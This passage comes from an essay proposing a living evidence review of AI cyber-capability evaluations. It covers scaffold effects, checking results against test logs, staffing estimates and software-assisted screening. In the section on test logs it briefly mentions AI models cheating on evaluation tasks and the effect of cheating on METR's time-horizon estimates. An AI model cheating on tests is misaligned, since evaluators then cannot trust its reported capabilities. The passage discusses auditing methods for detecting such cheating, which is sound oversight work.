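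The outcome would be worse if Northgate disclosed the fault without identifying the tasks. N-4 might have solved any number of the 20 faulty tasks, so its score on the other 100 could be anything from 46% to 66%. If Northgate then no longer stood by the result, the team would label it withdrawn. With the test logs, the reviewers could work out the corrected score themselves.

### Results too different to average

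Cyber evaluations are too unlike one another to combine, which is one objection to this plan. Batzner and colleagues note that even on a standard knowledge test, the model LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different testing software.

A reviewer also cannot correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, because the same change of scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test for AI agents, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered the older Claude Opus 4.1's score from 51.1% to 42.2%.

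The review should therefore publish a living evidence table with no pooled figure. It should compare scores only within one version of a test and between similar scaffolds. Heron and colleagues set a precedent in medicine with their review of infections without symptoms. The studies' results varied more with each update, and the team could not explain most of the variation, so it dropped the pooled estimate from the fifth and sixth versions. It instead reported the spread of results with a prediction interval, the range in which a future study's result would probably fall.

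A spread would be less useful for cyber tests, since a model can score 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. The team would have to write a short conclusion for each test, using "probably" and "may" as Cochrane does. This would disappoint a minister who wants one number, but any such number would depend mostly on which tests happened to be in the table.

### Checking results against the test logs

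A second objection is that reviewers who copy a developer's summary can't tell whether it is right. The log of each attempt, with the model's actions and its score, is the counterpart of a trial's individual participant data.

Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared each answer with the one in the official logs. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers and scored slightly above zero. The official result had recorded a technical fault as a lack of ability, and nobody could have discovered this from the score alone.

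Developers have good reasons not to publish the logs of a successful hacking attempt. The UK AI Security Institute also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. As a compromise, two reviewers could read a random sample of the logs on the evaluator's premises and publish only a record of what they checked.

The sample can be small. If a model had cheated in 10% of its successful attempts, reading 30 of those attempts would give a 96% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.9³⁰). Even one case would justify further questions, because METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating.

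Many requests will fail, because Weibel's team received only 35 replies to 165 queries about COVID-19 trials, so the reviewers should save theirs for results that would change a main conclusion. Much of the table would probably start out labelled "unverifiable", and readers could learn to ignore the label. The list of missing items should help, because readers can use it to distinguish a report that lacks only its logs from one that omits even the number of tasks. Developers can also see from the list exactly what to publish to have the label removed.

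### How much work it would take

The most serious objection is that nobody will keep the review going. Cochrane's teams lost their funding and went back to their normal jobs, and a cyber review could easily lose its team in the same way. These estimates assume two eligible reports in a quiet month and six in a busy one.

| Task | Assumption | Quiet month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen new records | 300 records, one minute each, two people | 10 hours | 10 hours |
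| Extract results | Three hours per report, two people | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Settle disagreements | One hour per report | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Check changes to source pages | 40 pages, three minutes each | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Write to evaluators | Half an hour per report | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Publish the notice or new version | | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | | 30 hours | 63 hours |

With equal numbers of quiet and busy months, this comes to about 560 hours a year, or a third of one full-time job. The workload in a quiet month is close to the 32 hours that the busiest of Cochrane's six pilot teams reported. The estimate for extraction is the least certain. Weibel's reviewers needed 21 to 27 minutes for an integrity check on one trial, but a system card can run to hundreds of pages. A funder could pay for this much work quite cheaply, but volunteers would probably struggle to sustain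 it.

The screening estimate could soon be too low. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in its main AI category grew more than sixfold over about the same period, according to 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese outlet QbitAI. If the team's 300 records grew as fast as arXiv's total submissions, screening would take about 20 hours a month in two years, or more than 60 if they grew as fast as the AI category.

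On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each author to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but the team should not count on the limit to reduce screening work.

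The limit could also push busy evaluators to publish elsewhere, but most eligible results appear on the websites of a few developers and institutes. If preprints became unmanageable, the team could search only for those by known evaluators and announce the change as a new major version.

The limit would not prevent the team from posting its own monthly updates on arXiv, which has separate rules for new versions of an existing paper. A bigger obstacle is that arXiv's computer science section now relies on outside peer review for review articles, as The Decoder reports. The team would do better to publish on its own website and deposit each version in a permanent archive.

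### What software could take over

If software replaced one of the two people in both screening and extraction, a busy month's work would fall from 63 hours to 40, not counting the time spent checking the software.

Reviewers have used such tools for years, mainly for screening. Heron and colleagues describe a team that trained a program on its own past decisions to automatically discard records very unlikely to be relevant. They warn that screening tools may work less well on observational studies than on randomised trials, whose authors use more standard terms. System cards are less standardised still, so an error rate measured on drug trials is a poor guide to how a tool would perform on them, and the review team would have to measure its own.

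Rereading a sample of discarded records is a misleading check on screening. Suppose the software discards 240 of the 300 records each month, and over several months a person rereads 300 discarded records and finds no eligible report. The true share of eligible reports among the discards is then probably below 1%. But 1% of 240 is 2.4 reports a month, and the review finds only six in a busy month, so the software could be missing more than a quarter of the eligible reports.

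A better test is to run the software on 60 reports that the team already knows are eligible. If the software keeps all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar reports. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the software or a developer changes the format of its system cards.

Small error rates add up in extraction too. If a program extracts each field correctly 95% of the time and a result has 15 fields, it will get only 46% of results entirely right, assuming errors are independent. At 99% per field, it will get 86% entirely right. One person should therefore check every field against the source, and a second should check any number that affects a main conclusion.

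The team also faces a conflict of interest that medical reviewers don't have, because the strongest models for reading system cards come from the companies that wrote the cards. The team should not use a company's model to extract that company's results, and should record which model it used for each row. If somebody later finds a fault in one of the models, the team will know which results to check again.
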